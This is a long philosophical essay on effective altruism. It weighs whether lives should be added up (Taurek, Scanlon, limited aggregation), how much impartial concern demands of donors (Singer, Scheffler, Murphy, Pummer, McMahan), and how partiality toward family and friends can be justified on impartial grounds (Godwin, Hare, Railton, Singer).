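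A compromise is to count every saved year as 1, whoever lives it, and to count cures as well. Oddly, if doctors save the woman in the wheelchair and then restore her ability to walk, they gain 1.3 units for each year she lives, and only 1 if they save the other woman. That seems a smaller fault than valuing a disabled woman's life at 0.7 of someone else's, but the compromise means giving up the idea that one number measures how much good a year of life contains.

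### Animals

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer argued that there is no reason to limit equal consideration of interests to human beings. If a pig and a man feel equal pain, the two pains count equally. Equal consideration doesn't mean equal treatment. In a later book he observes that a slap a horse would barely feel could badly hurt a baby, though a hard enough blow would hurt the horse as much.

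Someone can give a pig's pain the same weight as a man's without valuing their lives equally. Singer thinks a being that can plan for its future usually loses more by dying, and humans generally plan more than pigs do, so a person who weighs the pig's pain fully can still choose to save the man from a fire. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities tried to estimate how intense different animals' best and worst experiences can be compared with ours. Its middle estimates were about half the human range for pigs and about a third for chickens, and both depend heavily on how one interprets behaviour and brains. Even much lower figures would matter to a donor, because farmers kill more than 70 billion chickens a year.

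### Does anyone lose the total?

GiveWell illustrates its weights by asking which of three programmes is best if they cost the same: doubling the income of six very poor households for a year, correcting clubfoot in five children, or preventing one child's death from malaria. Assuming four people per household, the cash is worth 24 units under its weights, the clubfoot treatment 150, and the child's life no more than 134. The clubfoot treatment ranks highest, although each of the five children stands to lose far less than the child who would die.

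John Rawls objected to adding lives together in this way in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person may sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because the same person gets the benefit. Rawls thought that utilitarians such as Sidgwick extended this reasoning from one life to everyone's, as if society were a single person. When one person suffers so that others can gain, the one who suffers is not compensated. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism does not take seriously the separateness of persons.

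Rawls proposed that a society should arrange its economic inequalities to benefit its worst-off members, within limits set by basic liberties and fair opportunity. He meant this for a society's institutions, not for charitable giving, but a donor who borrowed the idea would look for the worst-off people before seeking the largest total benefit. She could also keep adding up benefits but give more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Rawls's objection to adding benefits across people doesn't by itself show that two deaths are no worse than one.

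In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) questions whether lives should be added up when deciding whom to save. He imagines owning a drug that six people need to survive. David needs all of it, while the other five need a fifth each. Most people think the owner should save the five. Taurek first supposes that the drug belongs to David. If we tell David that five deaths are worse than one, he can reply "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and none of the five would lose more than he would. Taurek thinks David may keep the drug, and that a friend who owned it and cared more about David than about the strangers could give it to him.

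He then argues that the friend's permission to save David undermines everyone else's duty to save the five. If the five had a contract for the drug, the owner couldn't escape it by saying that he preferred David. So if liking David is enough to release the owner from a duty to the five, the five deaths at stake never created much of a duty. Taurek concludes that an owner who knows none of the six has no duty to save the five either. He would toss a coin to give each person an even chance, even with fifty people on one side.

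Taurek's reason is that he cares about a person's death because of what that person loses, and no one suffers five people's losses. By contrast, if fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five rather than one because together they are worth more to him. "Suffering is not additive in this way," he writes, and many people's mild headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine.

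Taurek's view would leave a donor free to ignore cost per life. A gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that often kills babies, went on sale in the United States in 2019 at about $2.1 million. At GiveWell's cost per life saved, the same sum spent on bed nets would save about 380 children. On Taurek's view, a donor who pays for the one baby's treatment instead does nothing wrong, even if all the children are strangers.

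### Replies to Taurek

Taurek thinks that a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, and that a bystander's duty must match the man's. He accepts that a bystander may therefore save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies that the two duties needn't match. The man may favour his arm because it is *his*, and the bystander has no such reason. Likewise, Maya may save her daughter rather than five strangers and still have a duty to save five strangers rather than one.

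Cohen (2014), in *Don't Count on Taurek*, argues that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose a rescuer can save Ann, or Ben, or both Ben and Carl from drowning. She plans to save Ben and Carl, but if numbers don't count, she could just as well save Ann on a coin toss, so she switches to Ann. Ann and Ben have equal claims, so she switches again, to Ben alone. She now lets Carl drown for no reason, since she could save him along with Ben. Taurek could answer that two options aren't equally good just because she has no duty to prefer either, but he would then need a rule to stop her from making both switches.

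The most ambitious reply tries to start from something Taurek would accept. In *Save the Five*, Barnett (2025) imagines that a die roll has sent one of six people to a small island and the other five to a large one. The rescuer has one ship and doesn't know who is where. Sending it to the large island gives each person a 5/6 chance of rescue, and sending it to the small one gives each a 1/6 chance.

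Barnett then splits the decision into six, one for each person. In each, the rescuer can choose a plan that gives that person a 5/6 chance of being saved or one that gives them a 1/6 chance, and neither plan affects anybody else. Surely she should choose 5/6 each time. But choosing it six times is the same as sending the ship to the large island. So anyone who agrees that we should improve a person's chances when it makes nobody else worse off should agree to save the five, at least while we don't know who they are.

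Taurek's followers can say that the duty to save the five disappears once we know who is on the small island. Barnett asks what we would have to learn about that person. It seems absurd that the duty should disappear when we hear that they come second in the alphabet, or when we see their photograph. Barnett allows that knowing someone's life in rich detail might matter. But donors rarely know distant strangers that way, so he concludes that Taurek's view doesn't threaten effective altruism.

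The gene therapy fits Barnett's argument less well. The baby will probably die without treatment, whereas a single net has about one chance in 900 of preventing a death. A donor who compares only how much she can improve each individual's chances will pay for the baby's treatment. She will choose the nets if she instead considers the 380 children who will in fact die without them, each of whom loses as much as the baby does. Barnett's point about names and photographs supports the nets, because it is hard to see why those deaths should matter less when nobody can yet say whose they will be.

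Lawlor argues in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that numbers might matter without always deciding whom to save. On one such view, if we could save either five people or David alone, we would hold a lottery that gave the five a 5/6 chance and David 1/6. A donor who took this view might give most of her money, but not all, to the cheapest way of saving lives.

### The transmitter room

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon wanted to count lives without adding up trivial benefits. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he describes Jones, who is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. His hand is crushed and he is getting painful electric shocks. To free him now, rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, no matter how many people are watching.

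Someone who adds up all benefits has to say that, with enough viewers, Jones should wait for help. Scanlon avoids this conclusion because he holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that would allow it. People can object to a principle only on behalf of individuals, so the viewers can't combine their annoyance into one large complaint, and no single viewer has a complaint as strong as Jones's.

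The same restriction seems to stop five dying people from pooling their complaints against one person's. Scanlon answers with a tie-breaking argument, a version of which Kamm had developed earlier. Suppose we can save either Ann, or Ben and Carl. Ann's claim and Ben's balance each other. If we toss a coin, we do what we would have done had Carl not been there, and Carl can object that his life has made no difference. To meet his objection, we must let his claim break the tie and save him and Ben. The philosopher Michael Otsuka has replied that Carl's claim breaks the tie only in combination with Ben's, which looks like adding their claims together.

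If the argument works, donors may compare charities by how many deaths they prevent, which is enough to favour nets over the gene therapy. But it gives them no way to compare one death with five cases of clubfoot. It can also give minor benefits too much weight. If Carl had only a sore throat that we could cure while saving Ben, the argument would favour saving Ben over Ann. Kamm thinks a sore throat is irrelevant when lives are at stake.

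Under *limited aggregation*, smaller harms to many people can together outweigh a larger harm to one, but only if each smaller harm is serious enough to be relevant to the larger one. In 2014, Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed that a smaller harm is relevant if the person facing it could reasonably care more about avoiding it than about sparing a stranger the larger harm. Most people would forgive someone for letting a stranger die to keep the use of his legs, but not to avoid a headache.

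If lifelong clubfoot passes this test, a donor may add five cases together and prefer averting them to saving one child's life, as GiveWell's weights suggest. Cash is harder to judge, because doubling a very poor person's consumption for a year may mean regular meals, while an extra dollar for each of a million people is like the fifteen minutes of football. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* reports that about 38 per cent of respondents in the 2019 survey, whose preferences GiveWell wanted to learn, chose to save children's lives however much cash was on the other side, up to $10 million.

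No finite weight fits those answers, and GiveWell says that its model depends heavily on how it handles them. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question, since $10 million could save many lives. But IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that pilots in Kenya and India in 2025 tried several ways of reducing such confusion, and many people still put saving lives above large sums. Many gave moral principles as their reason. They agree with GiveWell that life-saving programmes come before cash, but not that enough cash would reverse the order.

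Limited aggregation can also lead to cyclic choices. Suppose a donor can prevent one death, a hundred people from each losing a leg, or 100,000 people from each losing a finger. A leg may be relevant to a life and a finger to a leg, though a finger is not relevant to a life. Between any two of these options, she should then save the legs rather than the life, the fingers rather than the legs, and the life rather than the fingers. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice between two options can depend on what else is available. When she can also save the life, the fingers no longer count because they aren't relevant to it, so she should save the legs. A donor who agrees with him can't keep one fixed ranking of charities by units per dollar, because adding a life-saving charity may change the order of the others.

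## How much equal concern demands of the giver

By GiveWell's figures, spending $5,500 on bed nets leads to a much better outcome than spending it on a holiday. This makes taking the holiday wrong only if we accept the maximising claim, that we must always bring about the best outcome we can, or a principle nearly as strong. Consequentialists accept the claim, and some of their opponents come close to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that Ross thought people must do as much good as they can whenever no other duty, such as keeping a promise, forbids it. Most people believe instead that many good acts are *supererogatory*, or admirable but not required.

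### The next child costs the same

Suppose Maya earns $70,000 a year after tax and accepts Singer's strong principle. She pays $5,500 for nets that save one child. On GiveWell's scale, she loses about 0.12 units and the child's life is worth 127. Another $5,500 will save another child, and under the principle her earlier gift doesn't count, so she must give again. Her tenth gift takes her from $20,500 to $15,000, a loss of about 0.45 units. Her twelfth leaves her with $4,000, a loss of about 1.2 units, which is still only a hundredth of the value of the child's life.

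To find where she could stop, suppose first that she spreads cash thinly among people who live on $700 a year. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, one more dollar is worth k/700 to them and k/y to her, where y is the income she has left. If she counts herself equally, she should keep giving while k/700 is greater than k/y, which means until she too has $700. If she counts her own wellbeing M times as much as theirs, she stops when k/700 = M × k/y, so she keeps

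y = M × $700

With an M of 20, she keeps $14,000 and gives away $56,000, or 80 per cent of her income. She needs an M of 100 to keep everything. These figures assume η is 1. If η is 2, she keeps about $3,100 with an M of 20.

Equal concern demands more of a giver who can fund bed nets than of one who can only give cash. By GiveWell's weights, a dollar spent on nets does about eleven times as much good as a dollar given to someone with an income of $700, so the income at which she may stop giving is about one-eleventh as high.

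| Weight Maya gives her own wellbeing (M) | Income she keeps if she gives cash | Income she keeps if she buys nets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $700 | $62 |
| 20 | $14,000 | $1,250 |
| 100 | $70,000 | $6,250 |
| 1,000 | $70,000 | $62,500 |

Nobody could keep a job in a rich country on $62 a year, so a donor who counted herself equally would stop giving while she could still earn a living. Singer allows for this, since people who wear themselves out do less good, but he accepts the rest of the demand. He wrote that in the conditions of 1971 people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering, and he thought this counted against ordinary standards, not against his argument. The sums also hold only if few other people give. If many did, each further life would cost more to save and each donor would owe less.

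### From muddy clothes to a fortune

The pond example supports a much smaller sacrifice than the most demanding duty requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an argument for that duty would have to start from a case in which everyone agrees that the rescuer must give up something like both his legs, and people don't agree about such cases.

Berkey's *Utilitarianism and Poverty* retells Unger's example of Bob, who is close to retirement and has put nearly all his wealth into an uninsurable Bugatti worth almost $3 million. He has parked it at the end of a disused trolley track. A trolley is about to kill a child trapped on the next track, and Bob can save the child only by diverting the trolley into his car. Most people think he must do it, although he will lose his comfortable retirement. Unger concludes that anyone with $3 million must give nearly all of it away, especially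 since the money would save many more children than one.

Bob loses his savings once, however, while a donor faces a new request every day. Travis Timmerman built an example in which the demand also repeats. Every day of her life, a woman finds herself surrounded by shallow ponds in which hundreds of children are drowning. Hackers take $200 from her account every five minutes, so each rescue costs her $200. She can stop them only by going to the bank, and at least one child will die while she is away. Timmerman thinks, though not everyone agrees, that on a few occasions in her life she may go to the bank and then to the theatre. If he is right, the example refutes Singer's strong principle, but it does not justify ordinary habits of giving, because she must still spend most of her life pulling children out of ponds.

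### A permission to favour oneself

Someone who thinks morality demands less has to explain why Maya may keep money that would do more good elsewhere, why she may also give it away, and why she must still ruin her clothes to save the child in the pond. In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, Kagan reviews several attempts and argues that few explain all three. David Heyd proposed that our reasons to help others and our reasons to pursue our own ends can't be compared in strength, so nobody goes wrong by following either. But then no need, however great, could outweigh a wish for clean clothes. Thomas Nagel thought the reasons can be compared. A woman who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a reason to practise that other people lack, and it may be stronger than her reason to help them. Kagan objects that giving up her practice to help strangers would then be a mistake, when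 most people would admire her for it.

Samuel Scheffler's answer, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982, revised 1994), was the *agent-centred prerogative*, a permission to give one's own interests and projects more weight than they have from an impartial standpoint. The M in the worked example is a prerogative of this kind. It lets Maya refuse to help when the good she would do is no more than M times what she would lose by helping, though she may still help if she wants to. No sensible M would let her refuse to save the child in the pond, because a life matters vastly more than clean clothes. Scheffler's reason for the permission is that people care about their own projects from their own point of view, and not in proportion to how much those projects matter to the world.

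Kagan replied that such a permission would also let people harm others for gain. If M is 20, a man living on $10,000 a year may keep a dollar that would do fourteen times as much good for a woman living on $700. But the prerogative depends only on how much the dollar would benefit each of them, not on whose it is, so it would also let him steal a dollar from her.

Scheffler could limit the prerogative to failures to help, but then he would need a separate rule against harming people. He rejected such rules, as Bennett notes in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*. The problem is less serious for someone who accepts them, as most effective altruists seem to. She can hold that stealing is wrong whatever it achieves and use the prerogative only to decide how much to give.

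Maya still has to choose a value for M, and every value gives uncomfortable results in some cases. If M is 20, she would have to live on $1,250 a year to pay for nets. If M is 1,000, she could let 1,000 strangers die to save herself, which some people will find callous. Whatever M is, she must give up her life if that would save enough strangers. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* tries to improve on Scheffler's theory by dropping the assumption that the good needed to require a sacrifice rises in fixed proportion to the size of the sacrifice.

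### Goods worth helping people to have

Garrett Cullity looked for a limit on how much we must give by considering what we owe to other people. In his example, a talented music student has no chance of a musical career without help that a passer-by could easily give. Cullity thinks the passer-by would be wrong to refuse. Yet the student could save several lives by selling her instruments and donating the proceeds along with her tuition money. On Singer's view, she does wrong by keeping the instruments and the money.

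Cullity then argues that we can't be obliged to help people get what it would be wrong for them to have. If a gangster's gun jams, his wish to fix it gives nobody a reason to help him. So if we ought to help the student pursue her music, it can't be wrong for her to pursue it, and then it isn't wrong for the rest of us to pursue similar things.

The argument depends on the judgement that we must help the student. A follower of Singer can say that the passer-by should spend even his small effort on someone in greater need. Berkey raises another difficulty. Cullity agrees with Singer that refusing to save a life is equally wrong whether the person is in a pond or in a distant country. Suppose the student is carrying her instruments past a pond where a child is drowning, and they will be ruined because she has no time to put them down before jumping in. If she may keep them rather than sell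 them to save a life overseas, it seems she may also let the child drown to protect them. Treating rescues as a special kind of duty would avoid this result, but then we could no longer learn much about charity from the pond case.

### Doing one's share

Another limit is each person's fair share of what is needed. In 1971 the refugees in East Bengal needed £464 million for a year, and governments and donors had given about £65 million. Eighty million people giving £5 each would have covered the rest, so one could argue that no one should have to give more than £5. Singer answered that this would be a good argument if everyone else were giving £5. Since they weren't, a second £5 would relieve suffering that the first had not.

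Liam Murphy thinks Singer's answer puts the burden on the wrong people. He argues that a person must do as much good as would be required of her if everyone did their part, but need not also do the share of those who refuse. This could still cost rich people a lot, but it would never bring them close to poverty, because so many of them would share the work.

Murphy's principle is harder to accept when the other potential helper is standing beside you. Two children are drowning, and two adults could each save one. If one adult walks away, the principle implies that the other may stop after saving one child if saving the second would require any further sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example in which two people could save a life for $10 each. If one refuses, the principle does not require the other to pay $20.

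Murphy replies that someone who left the second child would show a terrible character, even if she did nothing strictly wrong, and that every rival view also has consequences that are hard to accept. But most people think she does act wrongly, seemingly because the child will die, whoever else is to blame. The same reason applies to deaths from malaria. Murphy's complaint about unfairness is better directed at the people who don't give than at the children who need more because of them.

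### Would it be good to be a saint?

Susan Wolf's *Moral Saints* (1982) examines whether anyone should want to be a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Someone who spends all his time feeding the hungry or healing the sick has none left for reading Victorian novels, learning the oboe or improving his backhand. Wolf found such a life strangely barren and was glad that the people she cared about most were not saints. She thought it is not always better to be morally better, because people also have reasons to become interesting, accomplished or funny. She didn't conclude from this that morality should demand less.

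Wolf's argument against making morality the whole of life is persuasive, but it gives Maya little help in deciding what to do with a particular $5,500. The child who would die without the nets would also lose the chance to play the oboe. And Wolf's saint gives up every hour, while a donor who gives away half her salary still has her evenings. The argument helps explain why someone would refuse to become a saint, but it doesn't show how much less than a saint a good person may do.

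### If you give at all

Some philosophers set aside how much people must give and claim that, even if giving is optional, those who do give must give where it does the most good. This conflicts with the common assumption that people who may keep their money may also give it to any charity they like. In *Whether and Where to Give*, Pummer estimates that about half of the several hundred people he has asked find that assumption plausible.

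He argues against it with a case he calls *Arm Donor*. One stranger lies in the path of a runaway train, and a hundred lie in the path of another. You can stop one train, but not both, by putting your arm on its track, and you will lose the arm. Pummer assumes that you may refuse, because losing an arm is a great sacrifice. But if you do put your arm on a track, it seems wrong to save the one stranger and let the hundred die, since you would lose the arm either way. He concludes that it is wrong to do something much worse when the better act requires no greater sacrifice and everything else is equal.

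In a similar example from Joe Horton, two children are about to die in a collapsing building. You can save one or both, and either way the rubble will crush your arms. You are allowed to do nothing, but it would be wrong to save only one.

Horton noticed that if saving only one child is wrong and saving neither is permissible, then, strangely, a person who refuses to save both should apparently save neither. By the same reasoning, someone who will give only to the opera should keep her money. Pummer replies in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* that an act can be wrong and still be permissible *given* that you won't do what is best. If you are not going to save both children, you may save one. *Something Is Okay!* goes further and argues that doing some good is simply permissible, even if you don't do the most.

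### From arms to donations

McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, agrees that the rescuer must save both children, but doubts that the same reasoning applies to charity. He starts from Kagan's case of a woman who enters a burning building at some risk, finds a child and a caged bird, and can carry out only one. Even if she loves birds, she must take the child, because she has already taken the risk that entitled her to stay outside. McMahan then changes the case by putting the child near one entrance and the bird near another. Now she has to choose a door before she takes any risk, so going in for the child would still be a sacrifice she may decline.

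Most donors are in the second situation, since they choose a charity before they give the money. McMahan finds it hard to believe that a woman may go in to save the bird when she could reach the child through another door at no greater risk. He considers himself an effective altruist, and he doesn't think his argument allows the very rich to give however they like. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley left billions of dollars mainly for the care of dogs, but he thinks most of that money was not morally hers to give.

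His distinction matters for someone who pays a tenth of her salary into a charitable fund from which she can't withdraw it. If McMahan is right about the building, she can no longer appeal to her own sacrifice when she chooses where the fund should send the money, because she has already made it. If she had only promised to give the tenth, she could still make that appeal.

Berkey objects to the comparison for a different reason. In *Arm Donor*, you are allowed to refuse because you would lose an arm, and that loss gives you no reason to save one person rather than a hundred. In ordinary giving, people are allowed to refuse because they want to spend the money on projects they care about, and supporting a local theatre can be one of those projects. So the reason that allows someone to keep her money also allows her to give it to the theatre.

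On Pummer's principle, then, the clearest wrongdoers are people with no attachment to the charity they choose, such as someone who gives because of a well-made television advertisement. Berkey thinks effective altruists want to criticise many more donors than that. But the principle also applies to the large group of donors who care about a problem but not about any particular charity working on it. Someone who cares about blindness in this way does wrong by supporting a charity that achieves much less than another that fights blindness. Charities working on the same problem often differ greatly in how much they achieve, so this result is useful even if the principle never requires her to switch from blindness to malaria.

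### When a personal tie is a good excuse

Pummer doesn't think that every preference excuses a worse gift. He changes *Arm Donor* so that saving the hundred would mean losing your arm and getting a mild sore throat. It still seems wrong to save the one. Likewise, a donor who is only slightly fonder of dogs than of people should give to a much better charity for people, unless she is very badly off or has already sacrificed a great deal. He finds the principle less plausible as the extra sacrifice grows.

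Suppose the woman who wants to give £1,000 to the hospice that nursed her dying father would be entitled to keep the money because losing it matters enough to her. She would rather the hospice had it, so supporting the hospice presumably matters to her at least as much as keeping the money. If bed nets mean nothing to her, paying for them instead would be as great a sacrifice as losing the money, so the same permission covers her gift to the hospice. If she would be almost as glad to pay for the nets, she would sacrifice little by switching and has a much weaker excuse not to.

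This makes the excuse strongest for donors who care least about distant children, so something else must matter too. McMahan describes a racist who could save a white person and a black person at the same great cost to himself, but is willing to save only the white one. His repugnance is real, but it doesn't justify leaving the black person to die. So it also matters whether the donor's tie deserves respect, as do gratitude to the nurses who cared for a dying father and grief for a friend killed by a drunk driver. Pummer mentions the view that such a death could give the survivor a reason to campaign against drunk driving even if the campaign served none of her other wishes.

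The woman might instead use the £1,000 to pay the rent of a friend who has lost his job, and he may have a claim on her that no charity has.

### Why a tenth?

In practice the movement asks for much less than Singer's principle requires. Members of Giving What We Can pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they believe do the most good. Berg (2024) describes 10 per cent as more or less the benchmark for counting as an effective altruist, and notes that people who have met it can still give to less effective causes. A donor who gives the tenth can therefore support the hospice from the rest of their income.

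One defence of the pledge is that it lowers donors' wellbeing only a little. Andreas Mogensen, MacAskill and Ord have argued that giving money away usually reduces the donor's wellbeing less than people assume. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, giving a tenth lowers everyone's wellbeing by the same amount, about 0.15 of a unit for each year of giving. Maya's $7,000 would do roughly a thousand times that much good if she spent it on nets. Those figures make a strong case for giving at least a tenth, and an equally strong one for giving a fifth.

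A tenth of income is easier to defend as a public standard than a larger share. Suppose that 20 people in every 100 would agree to give a tenth and only three would agree to give half. If their incomes are similar, asking for a tenth raises a third more. Singer considered this kind of argument in 1972. Sidgwick and the philosopher J. O. Urmson had already warned that a code too demanding for ordinary people might lead them to ignore it. Singer thought where best to draw the line was a difficult empirical question. He also suspected that people's limits depend on what others around them give, so that a proposal to give away half one's income sounds absurd mainly where someone who gives 5 per cent counts as generous.

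Giving a flat tenth of income is a crude rule for the rich. With an M of 1,000, a donor buying nets would keep about $62,500 whatever she earned, so someone earning $700,000 would owe 91 per cent of her income, compared with about 11 per cent for Maya. Sinclair reports that Pummer's *The Rules of Rescue* treats a tenth as a minimum for many people, even after allowing for cost, autonomy and special connections.

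Singer added that the effects of a moral code matter only for deciding what we should require of other people, not what each of us ought to do. Maya could therefore be right to ask her friends for a tenth, and to praise them when they give it, while owing more herself.

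## Justifying care for family and friends on impartial grounds

In 1793 the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire in the palace of François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai. A rescuer can save either the archbishop, who is about to write his novel *Telemachus*, or a servant. Godwin thought the rescuer should save the archbishop, because the book would improve the lives of thousands of readers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) retells a version in which the servant is a chambermaid who turns out to be the rescuer's mother, and Godwin's answer is the same.

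In later editions of his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice*, Godwin replaced the chambermaid in the fire example with a valet, who might be the rescuer's brother or father. In the same chapter, *Of Justice*, he asks what "magic" there could be in the pronoun "my" that would overturn an impartial verdict. He adds that the valet ought to choose to die. He also denies that gratitude is a virtue, because a benefactor deserves esteem for helping a human being, regardless of whether that person was me.

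Godwin had two reasons for preferring Fénelon. The first was that a man with higher faculties is capable of a more refined happiness and is therefore worth more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone counts equally. The second was the benefit to Fénelon's readers. Anyone who adds up benefits across people, and accepts both the relationship claim and the maximising claim, has to take this second reason seriously.

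On 15 April 1800 the clergyman Samuel Parr preached a sermon in London against Godwin's "universal philanthropy", arguing that people's strongest and most lasting passions are for those close to them, and that nobody should demand of people what they cannot give. Singer writes that Godwin later accepted part of this argument, perhaps under the influence of his wife, Mary Wollstonecraft. But Godwin had already announced his change of mind in December 1799, in the preface to his novel *St Leon*, where he said he had wanted to revise the chapter for more than four years. If that is literally true, he changed his mind before January 1796, when he began to know Wollstonecraft well.

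Godwin explained his new position in 1801 in a reply to Parr, *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon*. He distinguished the *criterion* of a good action from its *motive*. The criterion was still the greatest sum of pleasure for everyone, but he no longer thought that people should usually act with that sum in mind. He thought a father should look after his child out of love, and that doing so would usually meet the criterion too, because the father knows the child's character and wants better than anyone else does. Godwin also observed that in most of the spare moments of a day, people can do little for strangers but can please the people they live with.

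Godwin then returned to the fire and wrote that a man who saved his father without hesitating might do less good than if he had saved Fénelon, but few people would blame him, because the same feeling would lead him to do a thousand good things. Godwin was no longer sure that the man would do less good, since the value of saving Fénelon had to be weighed against the value of the habit the man would break by doing so. Godwin still admired people who sacrificed their own children to the public good. He thought his mistake had been to choose an author as his example, and that readers would have agreed more easily if Napoleon had been in the burning building and only he could save France from despotism or anarchy.

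### Two levels of moral thinking

Later consequentialists have mostly defended family love in the same way. The best-known version is the *two-level view*, which the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare set out in *Moral Thinking* (1981). On this view, we should follow principles in daily life without much thought, because working out the consequences of a choice often takes too long and we are likely to get them wrong when our own interests are at stake. When we have time to reflect, we can ask whether our principles are the ones that lead to the most good, impartially considered. For example, when Maya's daughter wakes with a fever, Maya goes to her without thinking about other sick children. Later, she can ask whether the world is better off when parents respond this way.

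*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton 1984) describes two husbands to show how someone could accept an impartial justification for family life without being cold at home. John is devoted to his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him, he explains that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs best. Anne might reasonably feel hurt, because his explanation has so little to do with her. When Juan is praised in the same way, he says that he loves his wife, Linda, and that it means a lot to him to do things for her. Only when the friend asks about all the needier people he could help does Juan add that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that nobody could have one if they always asked who was in most need. He also says that people can't always put their families first.

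Juan doesn't look after Linda in order to produce the best results, but he would live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton calls such a person a *sophisticated consequentialist*, someone who wants to lead the life that does the most good but doesn't insist on calculating. He compares this person to a tennis player whose obsession with winning makes him play badly. On a coach's advice, the player learns to love the game for its own sake and plays better. His love of the game is real, even though he would have given up the new approach if it had failed.

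Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object to the condition itself. They think whether a relationship is a friendship depends partly on the terms on which each person would end it. Someone who would drop a friend when the friendship stopped serving the general good may not be much of a friend, however warmly he feels in the meantime. Railton had pointed out that most real commitments are conditional. For example, a woman can love both her husband and her child for their own sakes, although at most one of them can come first in a conflict.

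The condition seems more damaging the more easily it would end the relationship. Linda has reason to complain if Juan would leave her on discovering that he could do one per cent more good as a single man. But if he would leave only to avoid doing something terrible, his love is like most people's. A consequentialist can say that Juan should be the second kind of husband, because people who are always ready to leave make bad partners and get little good out of marriage.

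### Knowing whom we can help

Frank Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, argues that we should judge our actions by the results we can reasonably expect, and that we can predict our effects on a few familiar people much better than our effects on strangers. He compares focusing on those people to policing the crowd at a football match. Officers who each watch one section do better than officers who all roam around looking for trouble, though an officer should still leave her section when a disaster breaks out in the next one.

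Jackson's argument works better for time and attention than for money. Nobody can comfort Maya's daughter as well as Maya can, and a stranger abroad can't use the half-hour before bedtime. But if well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a dollar does about 100 times as much good for someone living on $700 a year as for someone living on $70,000. The argument justifies spending the dollar at home only if Maya's better knowledge of her family makes up for that difference, and a charity evaluator can gather much of the knowledge she lacks about strangers.

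The knowledge argument can't justify partiality in an example from the philosopher Michael Smith's *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Bloggs can give $100 either to his child or to a stranger, who would benefit slightly more. He knows this, and believes that nothing else depends on his choice, but he gives the money to his child. Smith thinks the objection to consequentialism is best understood as a worry about what would happen if large numbers of people always chose the greater benefit instead. They would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and nearly everyone would be worse off. Parfit called a theory with this feature *indirectly collectively self-defeating*, but he didn't think that made it false. A consequentialist can accept that people who try to follow the theory directly do badly by its own standard, and conclude that the world is better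 with people like Bloggs in it.

### Which ties pass the test

In his 2004 essay, Singer applies the two-level view to Sidgwick's list of duties. According to Sidgwick, Victorians thought they owed special kindness to parents, spouses and children, to other kin, to benefactors and friends, to neighbours and fellow-countrymen, and "perhaps" to people of their own race. Sidgwick was describing his contemporaries' morality, not endorsing it. Singer doesn't accept an intuition's popularity as evidence for it, so he asks whether we can justify each duty from an impartial perspective.

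Parents' favouritism towards their own children can be justified on impartial grounds partly because it is hard to prevent. Singer's evidence comes from the early kibbutzim, Israel's socialist collectives. The more radical ones raised all their children together in a children's house and frowned on parents who showed special affection for their own. Mothers crept in at night to hold their sleeping children, and presumably felt guilty about it. Singer concludes that a campaign against parental bias might produce little except guilt, and that children would probably do worse with paid staff than with loving parents.

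Later research supports him on the importance of closeness. In 1994 the psychologist Abraham Sagi and his colleagues compared 23 kibbutz infants who slept in a communal house with 25 who slept at home and had similar care during the day. Only 48 per cent of the first group were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80 per cent of the second. By the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had returned to having children sleep at home. The infants in both groups had parents who loved them, so the study measured the effect of spending nights apart. It is good evidence that small children need their parents nearby, but it does little to settle how much more money parents should spend on them than on strangers.

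Singer also cites evidence that children are more likely to suffer abuse from people who are not their biological parents. In 2009 Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues found high rates of maltreatment in Dutch stepfamilies but unusually low rates in adoptive families. An adult's commitment to a child may therefore matter more than a blood tie. This fits Singer's argument quite well, because he wants to justify the parent-child relationship rather than a preference for one's own genes.

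Friendship is easier to justify. Very few people can live happily without attachments to particular people, and friendship requires favouring one's friends. Anyone who wants people to have good lives should therefore want them to have friends.

Singer starts from premises similar to the early Godwin's but reaches the opposite conclusion about gratitude. Farmers all do better if those with a good harvest share food with those whose crops fail, but people stop sharing if their neighbours usually don't return the favour. Expecting gratitude therefore encourages cooperation, which gives everyone an impartial reason to support the expectation. It follows that grown children owe something to the parents who looked after them. This explanation also fits the common view that people owe much less to parents who abused or abandoned them.

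Impartial reasoning supports special obligations to neighbours and distant relatives only where those ties do some good. Suburban neighbours who barely speak may owe each other little more than calling the police when they see a burglar. A cousin who has not been in touch for decades and now wants a loan for a new house has no better claim to help than any other acquaintance. In rural India her claim might be stronger, because relatives there often support one another in hard times, and an impartial person has reason to uphold that system.

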